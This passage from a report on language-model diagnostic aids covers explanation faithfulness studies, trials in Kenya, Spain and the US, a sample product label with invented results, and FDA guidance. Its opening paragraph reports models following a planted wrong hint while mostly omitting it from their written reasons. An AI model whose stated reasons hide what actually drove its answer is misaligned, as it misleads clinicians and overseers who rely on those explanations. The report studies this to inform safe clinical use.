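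In their other experiment, whose results are harder to explain away, they added a line to each question stating that a certain wrong option was correct. GPT-5 then chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in its written reasons in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. A reader would have seen a medical argument for an answer that the hint had largely determined.

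Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In their experiments on general reasoning tasks, models mentioned hints far more often when they had more room to write, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Answer length may also have affected the medical experiment, but Claude mentioned hints most often even though Afolabi and colleagues kept its answers short. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasons are faithful. An incomplete explanation is still a problem for a doctor if it leaves out whatever decided the answer.

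A model's written reasons can still be useful as an argument to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no aid, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of this gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out steps and 75% when it didn't. In cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the steps made no significant difference. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed it about 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw no reasons.

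A doctor can check whether the facts in the model's explanation match the chart and whether its medical claims match a guideline. If both do, she has a reason to take the suggestion seriously, however the model arrived at it. But she can't infer that the model would have answered differently without those facts, or that nothing else influenced it. If her question included her own guess, the model's agreement isn't an independent second opinion, because the guess may have influenced the answer.

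### Substitutes for numerical limits

Developers can't give a language model a range for every input, but they can limit the product built on it. The simplest way is to list the tasks it may be used for. AI Consult, which used GPT-4o, worked inside the record system under instructions that set out its clinical role and the Kenyan guidelines it should follow. The trial tested the model with this setup, so the results don't apply to a clinical officer asking ChatGPT the same questions. No group in the trial used an unrestricted model, so researchers can't tell from it whether the restrictions made the advice safer.

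Citing a source for each answer partly makes up for the undisclosed training data. The product that Cusacovich and colleagues tested searches more than 1,000 clinical guidelines accepted by Spanish medical associations before it makes suggestions. The developer can list those guidelines, and doctors can look them up. However, the study compared the complete product with no aid at all, so it doesn't show how much the guidelines contributed. A link is also weak evidence by itself, because the guideline may not support the sentence beside it. The developer should have clinicians check a sample of links and should publish the share in which the guideline supports the sentence.

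Tests on the named task have the best evidence behind them, since all the trials described here are tests of that kind, but their results go out of date quickly. The Kenyan trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and was published in June 2026, and the paper presents it as a benchmark for one point in time. A hospital can't repeat a trial of 9,691 patients for every update. It could keep a few hundred past cases with agreed answers and test each new version on them before staff use it, which would catch a large decline in accuracy but not a rare new error.

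These studies provide less evidence that a model will refuse questions outside its stated scope. Neither the Kenyan trial nor the Spanish simulation measured refusals as an outcome. A developer could test refusal by asking the hospital's aid 300 questions it should decline, for example about children or drug doses. If it declined them all, the true failure rate for similar questions would probably be no more than about 1%, by the 3/n rule. The developer would also have to count how often the aid refused questions it should answer, because an aid that refused everything would pass the first test.

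With invented test results, a description of the hospital's aid might read:

> This aid is for doctors on adult wards. After an alert, it suggests possible causes and tests. It should refuse questions about children, pregnancy or drug doses. It uses another company's language model, and we don't know everything that model was trained on. It searches the 40 guidelines listed here and links each suggestion to one of them. We tested this version on 500 past alerts from this hospital, and its suggestions included the right cause for 410. When doctors described the same patients in different words, the suggestions changed for 60. The reasons it gives are arguments for you to check, not a record of how it reached its answer. We recommend leaving your own guess out of the question, because it can sway the result.

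The description covers the task, the user, the sources, the tests and the known weaknesses. A doctor still can't learn from it which kinds of patient appear rarely or never in the underlying model's training text.

### What regulators have said

The FDA's decision-support guidance fits some language-model aids well. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a clinician to review, if the software meets the other criteria. It should base its recommendations on information from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. An aid that links its suggestions to guidelines is much more likely to meet this condition than one that answers from its training text alone.

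The guidance is harder to apply to the training data. Under it, a developer should describe "the data relied upon" in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their patients. A developer might argue that this phrase means the guidelines and the test cases, but a strict reader would include the supplier's training text, which the developer can't describe. The hospital's aid would probably be a device anyway, because doctors would use it after an alert, when they have little time to review its reasons. Software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals also counts as a device.

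The law firm Covington reviewed the version of 6 January 2026 and found that it doesn't directly address how AI products can meet the criteria, or how the FDA will regulate chatbots for clinicians. Covington also found no new policy on health chatbots and symptom checkers for the public. The FDA has since asked, in a discussion paper, how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, so these questions remain open.

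Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Ethics committees and an independent safety board oversaw the trial, but no device regulator reviewed AI Consult before clinical officers used it with thousands of patients.
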